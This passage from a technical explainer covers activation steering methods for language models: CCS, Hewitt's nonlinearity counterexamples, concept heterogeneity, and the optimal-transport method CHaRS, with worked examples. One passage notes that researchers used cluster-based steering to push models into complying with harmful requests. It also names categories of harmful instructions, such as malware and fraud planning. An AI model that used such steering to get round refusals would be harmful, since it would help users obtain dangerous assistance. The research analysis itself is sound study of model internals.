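| Unsafe | Llama, layer 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.385 |

The autoencoder's directions were more consistent than the difference in means in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the difference in means was itself narrow and mostly produced text about cyberattacks. The autoencoder was not essential, since singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, scored higher in five cases, though it found different concepts. Filtering explains part of the improvement, because randomly chosen differences also became more consistent after the same filter.

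Hiramatsu and colleagues show that a steering vector can be split into parts with distinct effects, but they don't claim that their split is the only correct one. The directions depend on the autoencoder's starting values, its training sample and the number of features, and other splits may be equally valid.

### Contrastive covariance steering

Two contrast sets alone can't distinguish a confound from the concept, because both differ consistently between the sets. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) uses texts about other concepts to tell the two apart. If topic varies in the texts for many concepts, it probably isn't specific to the target concept.

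Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), averages the activations for each concept and then averages those averages to get a grand mean. The target concept's displacement δ is its own average minus the grand mean. Next, the method looks for directions along which the target's activations lie far from the grand mean and those of other concepts lie close to it. With every activation x measured from the grand mean, the score of a direction w of length 1 is

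score(w) = target average of (w·x)² − r × other concepts' average of (w·x)²

The constant r sets the penalty for variation in the other concepts. CCS finds the k perpendicular directions with the highest total score. These are the top eigenvectors of a matrix, so CCS needs no training. It then projects δ onto the space these directions span, which gives a single vector that the user adds as usual.

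For example, a target concept might have activations (4, 0) and (0, 2), and one other concept might have (−3, 1) and (−1, −3), all measured from the grand mean. The target's displacement is then (2, 1). The first entry's average square is 8 for the target and 5 for the other concept, so with r = 1 its score is 3. The second entry's averages are 2 and 5, so its score is −3. With k = 1, CCS keeps only the first direction, so the steering vector becomes (2, 0).

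The projection removes only variation that other concepts share. A confound that appears only in the target's texts also scores highly and stays in the vector.

Xenos and colleagues tested the projection by deliberately introducing a confound. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built two datasets of equal size. One had the natural mix of topics, while the other took about 90% of its examples from one group. They compared the full method with the unprojected displacement δ.

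Without projection, the skewed data reduced the AxBench score from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. The vector's cosine similarity with the planted topic direction was 0.849, so it pointed mostly at the topic. Projection lowered the similarity to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543, which is 88% of what CCS achieved on the balanced data. For reference, using the topic labels to subtract the topic direction from δ gave a score of 0.583. CCS came close without knowing the topics, though a single dominant topic is an easier case than several subtle confounds.

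CCS also did well on ordinary data, beating six other steering methods on all four benchmarks with each of three models. The benchmarks covered AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, CCS scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the difference in means and 1.03 for a simple prompt asking the model to include the concept. Prompting also beat CCS on AxBench with the other two models, but CCS beat prompting on the other three benchmarks.

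These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers did not use separate prompts to choose the steering strength for any method, and CCS also has k and r to tune. With k and r fixed at the same values throughout, CCS still beat all the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Most of the gain came from the projection. Adding it to a plain difference in means raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points, while the full method raised them by 0.36 to 0.47.

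Human raters ranked CCS and four alternatives in the same order as the language-model judge. They preferred CCS mainly because the concept was more visible, not because the text was more fluent or relevant. CCS also lost less of its effect over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B. The share of replies that were fluent and showed the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the difference in means.

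Xenos and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the vectors to see which words each one promotes most directly. For programming with dates, the top words for the difference in means were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while those for CCS were fragments of code for handling dates and times. The logit lens is quicker than generating example texts, but it ignores how later layers transform the vector.

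### One vector that steers for four tasks

Cleaning methods treat a vector as a sum of parts and assume that removing a part removes its effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against relying on this kind of assumption. The November note tests two claims that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024:

- **Composition as addition:** a model represents a combination of concepts by adding their directions. Feedback in an informal style, for instance, is the "feedback" direction plus the "informal" direction.
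- **Intensity as scaling:** the length of the vector along a direction represents how strongly a concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is there. An ambiguous reference to Monday adds a shorter "Monday" vector than a clear one.

Hewitt trained vectors by gradient descent to raise the probability of chosen responses. The objective included a KL penalty, which grows as the steered model's predictions move away from a reference, usually the unsteered model's predictions.

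In the first experiment, Hewitt trained one direction to steer for four tasks, each at a different strength. One task was to write with negative sentiment. At each strength, the direction steered for only one of the tasks. Changing the strength therefore changed which behaviour the direction produced, not just how intense it was.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steered the model toward its own task. Adding both steered it toward an unrelated third task. If adding vectors always combined their effects, the sum would have produced a combination of the first two tasks.

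Both results are possible because later layers are not linear. Let s be the steering strength, and take three units that output max(0, s), max(0, s − 1) and max(0, s − 2). The first output, minus twice the second, plus the third, is 1 when s = 1 and 0 when s is 2 or more, so a layer that combines them this way responds to a direction at one strength but not at higher ones. If a and b are the strengths of two vectors, a unit that outputs max(0, a + b − 1) gives 0 when only one vector is present at strength 1, and 1 when both are. These toy circuits show how a later layer could treat one direction as several signals, or a sum of vectors as something new.

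### Are trained vectors natural?

One objection is that gradient descent can find vectors that the model would never produce on its own. A vector with thousands of free entries might work through quirks in the later layers, much as small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a classifier. If so, Hewitt's vectors reveal little about how the model represents concepts without steering.

Earlier work suggests that training can produce many different vectors for the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, by a researcher in a 2024 AI safety training programme, describes more than 800 trained vectors that each make a model write code, although all are at right angles to one another. The squared cosine similarities between one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so a typical vector in a set of 800 can have a similarity of at most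 about 0.035 with any single "code" direction. Either a component that small is enough to make the model write code, or the model can reach the same behaviour through many directions.

The argument for difference-in-means vectors is that they come from activations the model produced on real text. Later layers learned to process such activations during training, so they are more likely to process a typical difference between them as they usually would. Hewitt credits a 2026 essay by Africa with a partly similar argument and grants that it has some merit.

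But Hewitt sees no good reason to call these vectors more natural. The average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is itself odd, and the model may never produce it. Cao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Hewitt in a separate study also found that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

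A vector can steer well without matching the model's own representation, so the second argument is inconclusive. But trained vectors don't always just reflect quirks of their training data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* found that vectors trained on one example could change a model's behaviour on other inputs too.

A direction could be defined as natural if the model itself adds it to the residual stream. Each neuron in a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, adds one fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering with these vectors works about as well as trained methods and needs no training or labelled examples. Repeating Hewitt's experiments with combinations of neuron vectors, at strengths the neurons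 reach on ordinary text, would be a fairer test of whether unnatural directions explain the results.

Even if the vectors are unnatural, they are counterexamples to the claims that every direction has one meaning at every strength and that the effects of any two steering vectors add up. A vector that makes a model more honest at one strength could do something else at another. Hiramatsu and colleagues based their descriptions of vectors on answers steered at a single medium strength, so the descriptions may not hold at other strengths. Users should test a vector at the strength and in the combination they plan to use.

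The counterexamples don't show how often this happens with vectors that nobody trained to behave this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, which is all the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis requires. Some evidence also suggests that ordinary vectors behave roughly linearly within limits. Xu and colleagues found that preference for the steered concept rose in proportion to strength before levelling off. Xenos and colleagues raised a contaminated vector's score from 0.306 to 0.583 by subtracting a single topic direction, as one would expect if the topic and the concept were mostly separate parts of a sum.

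## Why can one vector fail when a concept comes in several kinds?

Even a vector with no noise or confounds can fail if different examples of the concept need to be steered differently. A **heterogeneous concept** is one whose examples fall into several kinds, or sub-concepts, that lie in different regions of activation space or need different steering directions. Toxicity is probably one. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that applying the same shift to every input overlooks these differences and gives inconsistent control. Their method, CHaRS, computes a direction for each input instead.

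### Insults and threats

Suppose activations have two entries, and 75% of the toxic texts in a contrast set are insults and 25% are threats. The insults centre on (0, 0), and their harmless counterparts, such as blunt criticism, centre on (0, 4). The threats centre on (10, 0), and their harmless counterparts, such as firm warnings, centre on (14, 0). To become harmless, an insult has to move by (0, 4) and a threat by (4, 0).

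The toxic texts average 0.75 × (0, 0) + 0.25 × (10, 0) = (2.5, 0), and the harmless ones average 0.75 × (0, 4) + 0.25 × (14, 0) = (3.5, 3). The difference in means is therefore (1, 3).

| | Insults | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Goal | (0, 4) | (14, 0) |
| Position after adding (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (11, 3) |
| Distance from goal before steering | 4 | 4 |
| Distance from goal after steering | 1.4 | 4.2 |

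The vector works worst for threats, the rarer kind. It points 18 degrees away from the direction in which insults should move and 72 degrees away from the direction in which threats should move, so the threats end up slightly further from their target than they started. The average distance over all the toxic texts still falls from 4 to 2.1, because most of them are insults.

The difference in means here is the average of the right moves, weighted by how common each kind is:

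v = 0.75 × (0, 4) + 0.25 × (4, 0) = (1, 3)

With two kinds, the vector's error on each kind is the other kind's share of the examples times the distance between the two right moves. The distance is 5.7, and the vector is off by a quarter of that for insults and three-quarters for threats. If threats had needed (0, −4), the opposite of the move for insults, the vector would have been (0, 2) and would have pushed every threat the wrong way.

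Changing the steering strength barely helps. The best strength for the threats is 0.4, which still leaves them 3.8 from their goal. Using equal numbers of insults and threats would give the vector (2, 2), which spreads the error evenly but still leaves both kinds 2.8 from their goals.

The example assumes that both contrast sets contain the two kinds in the same proportions. If half of the harmless texts were firm warnings, their average would be (7, 2) and the difference in means would be (4.5, 2). Most of the 4.5 would then come from the gap between the two regions, which is the sort of confound the previous section described.

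A single vector can work even when the kinds of a concept lie in different regions. If the harmless counterparts of the threats were centred on (10, 4) instead of (14, 0), both kinds would need to move by (0, 4). The difference in means would also be (0, 4), so it would move every text to its goal, even though the insults and threats are still 10 apart. We therefore can't tell from a picture of two clusters of activations whether one vector is enough. We need to know whether the clusters have to move in different directions.

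### A range of directions

In the simplest case, each contrast set forms a single cloud and the two clouds have the same shape. Abdullaev and colleagues point out that if the clouds are also bell-shaped, adding the difference in means is the smallest change that turns one into the other.

A concept might instead correspond to a range of similar directions. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe that a linear probe's direction changes with its training data. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts that show a concept, such as "bird" or "town", and 5,000 that don't. They then trained 1,000 probes, each on 1,000 texts drawn at random from each set, which gave 1,000 directions for one concept.

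Zhao and colleagues summarise the directions with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution called the Gaussian Concept Subspace. It has an average and a variance for each entry of the vector, and treats the entries as independent to keep the calculation simple. They can then draw new vectors from within one standard deviation of the average. When they used these vectors to make film reviews more joyful, they found a better balance between joy and fluency than with a vector from a difference in means or a single probe.

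This method measures how uncertain the direction is, not how varied the concept is. Suppose we repeatedly drew 1,000 pairs of toxic and harmless texts from the example above and computed a difference in means for each draw. The share of threats would vary by only a percentage point or two, so most of the vectors would fall between about (0.95, 3.05) and (1.05, 2.95). None would come close to (4, 0), the correct vector for threats. Drawing more samples of the same mixture makes the average direction more reliable but doesn't reveal the different kinds of toxic text.

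### Circles

Some concepts have values that repeat in a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and plotted the activations of the day's name along the two directions in which they varied most. At many layers, the seven days formed a circle. The twelve months did the same in questions about the calendar.

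If a model represents the days of the week in a circle, no single vector can shift every day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday. If a researcher used all seven days as one contrast set and the day after each as the other, both sets would contain the same seven days. The difference in means would therefore be zero, even though each day needs a nonzero step to reach the next.

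A circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 also arranges days and months in circles but fails at the calendar questions. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days represent anything in a model. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, then steered the model along it in equal steps.

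The model's predictions changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as if the model were switching from one day to the next. If the circle were continuous, they should have changed steadily. Steering at layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes. The researchers suggest that early layers represent the day, while late layers represent the words the model is about to write.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose activations might fall between the days. Earlier work had found that a time early in the day shifts the activation towards the previous day, and a late one shifts it towards the next. They confirmed this, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Steering along the circle hardly changed the hour at which the model predicted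 a train would leave, whereas an equally large push in another direction changed it by one or two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

The days of the week therefore seem to be seven clusters arranged in a circle. Changing the surrounding text moved the activations for all seven days together without rotating them around the circle. A vector from Monday to Tuesday would therefore probably be much the same in different contexts, even when the activations are in different regions.

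### Clusters of harmful instructions

The main evidence that harmfulness comes in several kinds is from Abdullaev and colleagues. They recorded the activation of the last token of each instruction in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, grouped the activations with k-means, and plotted them in two dimensions, coloured by group. They call the plots instances of "feasible heterogeneity".

K-means divides points into a number of groups, K, that the user chooses. It starts with K centroids, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It always returns K groups, even if the data has no gaps. Given the whole numbers from 1 to 8 and K = 2, it puts 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in the other, although 4 is as close to 5 as it is to 3. So the colours in the plots are not evidence of separate clusters.

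The shapes in the plots are better evidence, but they depend on how the researchers reduced thousands of dimensions to two. Half of the plots use the first two principal components. These can hide clusters that are separate in other directions, but they can't split a single bell-shaped cloud in two, though chance clumps can appear in a small sample. The other half use t-SNE, which is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours but distorts larger distances. It can show separate clumps in data drawn from a single cloud.

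Abdullaev and colleagues also read the instructions in each group. For Gemma 2 9B, they divided harmful instructions into ten groups and then labelled each one, using labels such as "Malware & cyberweapons", "Deception & misinformation" and "Theft & fraud planning". Many of the groups are easy to recognise from the examples, so k-means picked up something people can see in the instructions.

But the groups seem to reflect the form of the request at least as much as the kind of harm. All four examples in the theft and fraud group ask for an outline of a plan or strategy, and most examples in the harmful apps group begin with "Develop". Suicide and self-harm appear in three groups, one with direct instructions, one with persuasive writing such as song lyrics, and one with books, videos and websites. If a model refuses all these requests for the same reason, the same push might work on all of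 them, as in the version of the example where both kinds needed (0, 4).

The labels are weak evidence too, because the researchers added them after seeing the groups, and people can find a theme in most collections of similar texts. The group labelled "Harmful products & media" includes a fake online shop, a social media account for grooming, and a story that blames a child for being harmed. A stricter test would be to give only the labels to someone who had not seen the groups, ask them to sort new instructions, and check how often their choices matched the k-means groups.

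There is also no clear evidence of a definite set of kinds in the results for different numbers of groups. Abdullaev and colleagues used the groups to steer models into complying with harmful requests, and tried every number of groups, K, from 1 to 15. Several values above 1 worked better than a single vector, but success rose and fell with no clear pattern. If the instructions came in ten kinds, for example, we might expect success to improve up to K = 10 and then level off.

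### Several kinds of truthful answer

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for clusters in the activations of single attention heads. For one head of Llama 2 7B, it plots the activations for true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions along their first two principal components. The true answers formed more than one peak. Shifting all the false answers by the difference in means moved them into only part of the region that the true answers occupied. Splitting the false answers into two clusters and shifting each by its own vector covered more of that region.

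Wang and colleagues report the same effect in other heads and models. The plot uses principal components, so the projection method probably didn't create the peaks, but smoothing a small sample could have. The plot doesn't show what the peaks represent, though they might correspond to different topics in TruthfulQA. Covering more of the region also doesn't mean each answer has moved to the right place. For example, a false answer about history could land among true answers about health without making the plot look any worse.

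Wang and colleagues speculate that the peaks are different ways of being truthful, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals to comment. If so, a single vector might push many answers towards refusals, which are never false but tell the user nothing. In their data, refusals by Llama 2 7B fell from 36.5% of answers without steering to 31% under the single-vector method of Li and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues describe this as a rise. The share of uninformative answers did rise, from 37% to 45%.

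Avoiding refusals also doesn't require clusters. A method that applies the same pair of projections to every input reduced refusals to 7.6%, slightly below the 8.1% that the better version of *IDEEA* achieved. These results are consistent with there being several kinds of truthful answer, but could also occur without them.

Wang and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on how distinct the clusters are. They chose the number of clusters for each head by silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. Steering with the highest-scoring number of clusters worked less well in all six models than a similar method that used equal numbers of clusters for true and false answers.

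The researchers blame noise in the clustering, which a fixed number of clusters helps to offset. But if true answers fell into a few obvious groups, the number of clusters that best described the data should have worked well for steering. In Llama 2 7B, steering worked best with five or six clusters, and six was the most they tried. The extra clusters may help because they let the steering direction vary across activation space, whether or not each one corresponds to a kind of truthful answer.

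### Word senses

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, look for clusters without choosing their number in advance. They average the directions of all the activations for a concept and measure each activation's cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) from this average. They then plot the share of activations within each distance. If the curve rises, stays flat and rises again, some activations are close to the average direction, some are far from it, and few are in between. For the concept "stripes" in an image model, the curve had this shape, with two steep rises.

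This test can miss clusters of similar size. Suppose activations point in one of two directions at right angles. If 75% point one way and 25% the other, their distances from the average direction are 0.05 and 0.68, so the curve has two rises. If the split is even, all of them are 0.29 from the average direction, so the curve has only one rise.

Tang and colleagues tested clusters of activations by steering between them instead of relying on plots. They divided the activations for ambiguous words into clusters and steered Qwen 2.5 1.5B from one cluster's centroid towards another's. For "church", one direction produced text about "a community of all the members of Christ" and the other about "a big, old building". For "plant", the model described either a facility for processing waste gas or something with long, bushy stems. For "state", it described either a population or the condition of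 a system.

In these cases, the clusters correspond to differences that affect what the model writes, and averaging them would mix two unrelated meanings. But the researchers selected the examples and left systematic tests to future work. They also used large pushes, at 60% to 90% of the typical length of an activation. Words with two dictionary meanings are also an easy case, and a concept such as toxicity, whose kinds share a meaning, may not divide as cleanly.

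### What a model says about risk and what it does

A concept can also need several directions because it affects different kinds of output. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied whether one vector can change both how much risk a model says it would take and how much it actually takes. They measured behaviour with two games, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon. In both, the player continues for a growing reward but may lose it by going too far. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one about personality and one about risky activities.

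The researchers computed vectors in nine ways and tested them on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of random directions, and counted it as real if the result exceeded 3.5. The table shows the median effects, with the nine methods in four groups.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
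| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors made from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change their behaviour in any of 40. Vectors made from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, but had little effect on what the models said about themselves. Raising the steering strength did not make either kind of vector work reliably on both self-description and behaviour.

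The task instructions seemed to be an exception, but much of their effect on behaviour came from surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions for these cues from the vectors, only 32% of the effect remained.

The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report. Removing the directions for one from the vectors for the other left those vectors with 92% to 102% of their effect. Combining one vector of each kind, with opposite signs, made a model report more risk while taking less, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of combinations.

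This is stronger evidence against a single vector than any of the plots, because it measures the directions' effects and compares them with those of random directions. However, it concerns different directions rather than different regions. It also doesn't show that clustering would have found the two kinds of output, because the researchers knew them in advance. Behaviour may itself come in several kinds, since vectors from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. These vectors may represent how to play that game more than a general willingness to take risks.

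### Testing whether clusters matter for steering

The evidence so far shows that activations for some concepts are unevenly spread, and that some concepts with a single name need several directions. To connect these two findings, researchers would have to show that different clusters in the activations need different steering vectors.

Researchers could start by splitting each cluster's examples in half at random and computing a vector from each half. The two vectors from one cluster will differ only by noise, and vectors from different clusters should differ by clearly more than that. If they don't, the clusters are probably like the seven days of the week in different contexts, where the positions change but the directions between days stay the same.

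The next step is to test each cluster's vector on new inputs from every cluster. In the example, the insult vector (0, 4) moves insults exactly to their goal but leaves threats 5.7 from theirs, further than with no steering. The shared vector (1, 3) leaves both kinds at distances between these two. The comparison needs randomly chosen groups as a control, because using many vectors gives a method more settings to tune, which might improve results by itself. It also needs groups based only on the form of the request, such as the opening verb, to check whether the clusters add anything beyond form.

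In the example, giving each kind its own vector would bring insults 1.4 closer to their goal and threats 4.2 closer, so rare kinds whose right move differs most from the average should improve most. Rare kinds contribute little to an average score, so researchers would have to report results for each kind separately to see this improvement.

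## How does CHaRS choose a direction for each input?

CHaRS, which Abdullaev and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the single steering vector with several displacements, each running from a cluster of activations in one contrast set to a cluster in the other. It matches the clusters using optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging a collection of things with as little total movement as possible. To steer an activation, it takes a weighted average of the displacements, giving the most weight to those that start nearest to that activation.

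### Optimal transport

*Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) introduces its subject with an example from the French mathematician Gaspard Monge. A worker with a shovel has to decide where each shovelful of sand should go to turn a pile into a sand castle with as little effort as possible. In steering, the pile is the set of source activations, such as those of toxic texts, and the castle is the set of target activations. The effort of moving an activation is the square of the distance it travels.

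Monge's 1781 version of the problem requires everything at one starting point to go to the same destination, which isn't always possible. Suppose 75% of the toxic texts are insults and 25% are threats, while the harmless texts are half blunt criticism and half firm warnings. If all the insults go to one destination, it receives at least 75% of the texts, but each destination should receive 50%.

In the 1940s, Leonid Kantorovich solved this by allowing the texts at one source to be split among several targets. The solution is a transport plan, a table whose entry P_ij is the share of all texts that moves from source i to target j. Each row must add up to the share of texts at that source, and each column to the share that belongs at that target. The optimal plan is the table that meets these conditions with the lowest total cost. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, describes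 the approach as comparing distributions by working out how mass should move.

### Why the difference in means is an optimal map

Let m₁ be the average of the source activations and m₂ the average of the target activations. The moves in any plan average to m₂ − m₁, because this average depends only on where the activations start and end. The average squared length of the moves is never less than the squared length of their average, so it is at least |m₂ − m₁|² for every plan. Adding m₂ − m₁ to every activation gives exactly this value. If the target distribution is a shifted copy of the source, this addition turns the source into the target, so it is the map with the smallest average squared length.

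The mean and standard deviation describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in one dimension. In more dimensions, a covariance matrix replaces the standard deviation and describes how widely the points spread in each direction. Two Gaussians with the same covariance are shifted copies of each other, so the optimal map between them shifts every point by the difference in means.

If the covariances differ, the optimal map also has to stretch or squeeze the cloud. In one dimension it is

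T(x) = m₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(x − m₁)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the source and the target. When they are equal, this becomes x + (m₂ − m₁). In more dimensions, a matrix replaces the ratio σ₂/σ₁.

Rodríguez and colleagues show that most earlier steering methods amount to a shift of this kind, so they are optimal only if both contrast sets have the same spread. In Gemma 2 2B, the spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences differed, which is why *Linear-AcT* rescales as well as shifts. Abdullaev and colleagues keep the plain shift and instead drop the assumption that each contrast set is a single cloud.

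### Matching the clusters

CHaRS treats each contrast set as a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell-shaped clouds of different sizes. As *Gromov-Wasserstein-like Distances in the Gaussian Mixture Models Space* (2023) explains, a mixture with enough clouds can approximate practically any distribution as closely as desired. The optimal plan between two mixtures is hard to compute, but the problem is much simpler if the plan must also be a Gaussian mixture. It then reduces to a small table that matches whole clouds, together with the Gaussian map above for each matched pair.

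To find the clouds, CHaRS runs k-means on each contrast set separately. This gives K source clusters with centroids aᵢ and K target clusters with centroids bⱼ, along with the share of its set that each cluster contains. The texts don't have to come in pairs, because the method matches clusters rather than individual texts. The cost of matching two clusters is the squared distance between their centroids:

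C_ij = |aᵢ − bⱼ|²

In the example from the previous section, where both contrast sets have the same 75% to 25% mix, the centroids are (0, 0) for insults, (10, 0) for threats, (0, 4) for criticism and (14, 0) for warnings. The costs are:

| | Criticism | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 16 | 196 |
| Threats | 116 | 16 |

The cheapest plan sends all the insults to criticism and all the threats to warnings.

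CHaRS does not compute exactly this plan. It minimises

Σ P_ij C_ij + λ Σ P_ij log P_ij

The second sum is the plan's negative entropy, which is lowest when the plan spreads the texts over many pairs of clusters. Reducing λ therefore makes the plan less spread out and brings it closer to the one that minimizes the first sum alone.

The entropy term makes the plan easy to compute with a procedure called Sinkhorn iterations. It starts from a table with the entries exp(−C_ij/λ), rescales each row so that it has the right sum, does the same for each column, and repeats both steps until the table stops changing. With λ = 66, the row for insults starts as (0.785, 0.051), which sums to 0.836. It should sum to 0.75, so the first step multiplies it by 0.897 to give (0.704, 0.046). Rescaling the columns then upsets the row sums slightly, but after a few rounds both are right, and the plan is:

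| | Criticism | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.704 | 0.046 |
| Threats | 0.046 | 0.204 |

This plan sends about 18% of the threats to criticism. With λ = 20, fewer than 1 in 500 would go there.

The value 66 is the median of the four costs. The released code for the toxicity experiments also sets λ to the median cost, according to *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026), an independent test of CHaRS whose results come later. Sinkhorn iterations are useful mainly for large problems. When Abdullaev and colleagues varied the number of clusters, they used at most 15 per contrast set, and an exact plan for so few would also be quick to compute. So in practice, the entropy term mainly blurs the matching here.

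### Routing an activation

Each pair of clusters has a displacement, the vector from the source centroid to the target centroid:

v_ij = bⱼ − aᵢ

The displacement is (0, 4) from insults to criticism and (4, 0) from threats to warnings. To combine the displacements for a new activation x, CHaRS measures how close x is to each source centroid with a kernel, a function that is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance:

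k(x, aᵢ) = exp(−|x − aᵢ|² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. The push is the average of the displacements, weighted by both the plan and the kernel:

v̂(x) = Σ P_ij k(x, aᵢ) v_ij / Σ P_ij k(x, aᵢ)

Both sums run over all pairs of clusters. The edit is x ← x + αv̂(x), with a steering strength α as before.

Row i of the plan adds up to the size of source cluster i. The cluster's total weight, called its routing weight, is therefore its size times its kernel value, divided by the sum of these products over all source clusters. The plan then divides each routing weight among the target clusters.

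Suppose a new text has the activation (8, 0), the kernel is exp(−d²/20), where d is the distance to the centroid, and λ is small enough that the plan is practically exact. The squared distance is 64 to the insults and 4 to the threats, so the kernel values are 0.041 and 0.819. Multiplying by the cluster sizes gives 0.75 × 0.041 = 0.031 and 0.25 × 0.819 = 0.205. The routing weights are therefore 13% for insults and 87% for threats, and the push is

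0.13 × (0, 4) + 0.87 × (4, 0) = (3.48, 0.52)

If the text is a threat, it should move by (4, 0) to (12, 0). CHaRS leaves it 0.7 from that point, while the difference in means, (1, 3), leaves it 4.2 away. The push changes smoothly between the clusters:

| Activation | Weight of insults | Weight of threats | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 99.8% | 0.2% | (0.01, 3.99) |
| (5, 0) | 75% | 25% | (1, 3) |
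| (8, 0) | 13% | 87% | (3.48, 0.52) |
| (10, 0) | 2% | 98% | (3.92, 0.08) |

At (5, 0), halfway between the centroids, the kernel values are equal, so the routing weights are the cluster sizes and the push is exactly the difference in means. With K = 1, every activation receives the difference in means, so ordinary steering is a special case of CHaRS.

Blurring the plan removes much of the benefit. With the plan for λ = 66, the push at (8, 0) would be (1.37, 1.12), which would leave the threat 2.9 away from where it should be.

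The push also depends on the bandwidth σ, which Abdullaev and colleagues write that they set to the median of the squared distances from x to the centroids. At (8, 0) this median is 34, so the kernel formula would divide the squared distances by 2 × 34² = 2,312. Both kernel values would then be close to 1, and the push would be (1.02, 2.98), almost the same as the difference in means. But Makarov notes that the released code divides each squared distance by the median itself. Dividing by 34 gives routing weights of 34% and 66% and a push of (2.64, 1.36). Implementing the printed formula could therefore give results much closer to ordinary steering than the released code does.

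CHaRS adds little to the running time because it only compares each activation with K centroids. Abdullaev and colleagues found that steering Qwen 2.5 7B with CHaRS was less than 2% slower than steering it with one vector on two sets of prompts. The routed push can also replace the fixed direction in a projection edit.

### Where CHaRS departs from the theory

CHaRS does not guarantee that its map turns the source distribution exactly into the target distribution, or that the map has the lowest possible transport cost. Requiring the plan to be a Gaussian mixture usually raises this cost above the true optimum, and the entropy term raises it further. CHaRS also assumes that the two clusters in each matched pair have equal covariances, so it shifts the source cluster without changing its shape.

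The routing weights are approximate too. In a true mixture, a cluster's weight would be the probability that x came from it. The kernel gives this probability only if the clusters are round and all have the same width σ. Under these conditions, the text at (8, 0) would have a 13% chance of being an insult. Real clusters are probably stretched in some directions, and k-means does not measure their shape. Makarov points out another mismatch in the toxicity code, which builds the clusters from averages over whole texts but routes the activations of single tokens.

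Averaging the displacements can cause larger errors. A transport plan may send part of a cluster to one target and part to another, but CHaRS moves every activation along the average of the two. Take the earlier case in which half of the harmless texts are warnings. The exact plan sends all the threats to warnings, as it should. But criticism has room for only two-thirds of the insults, so the remaining third also goes to warnings. The average displacement for insults is

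2/3 × (0, 4) + 1/3 × (14, 0) = (4.67, 2.67)

This moves a typical insult to a point between criticism and warnings, where there may be no harmless texts. The insult starts 4 from the centre of criticism and ends up 4.9 from it.

CHaRS therefore works as intended only if both contrast sets contain matching kinds of text in similar proportions, which few researchers would check when they collect toxic and harmless texts. CHaRS uses standard optimal transport, which requires the proportions to match. Some other versions, called "unbalanced" transport and covered in Peyré's textbook, relax this requirement.

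### The low-rank variant

The displacements lie in a small part of activation space, however long the activations are. Let v̄ be the average of the displacements, weighted by the plan, and let ā and b̄ be the averages of the source and target centroids, weighted by cluster size. Then

v_ij − v̄ = (bⱼ − b̄) − (aᵢ − ā)

The K differences aᵢ − ā add up to zero when weighted by cluster size, so any one of them can be computed from the others, and they span at most K − 1 dimensions. The same is true of the differences bⱼ − b̄, so the two sets together span at most 2K − 2 dimensions. With four clusters in each contrast set, every push is v̄ plus a combination of at most six directions.

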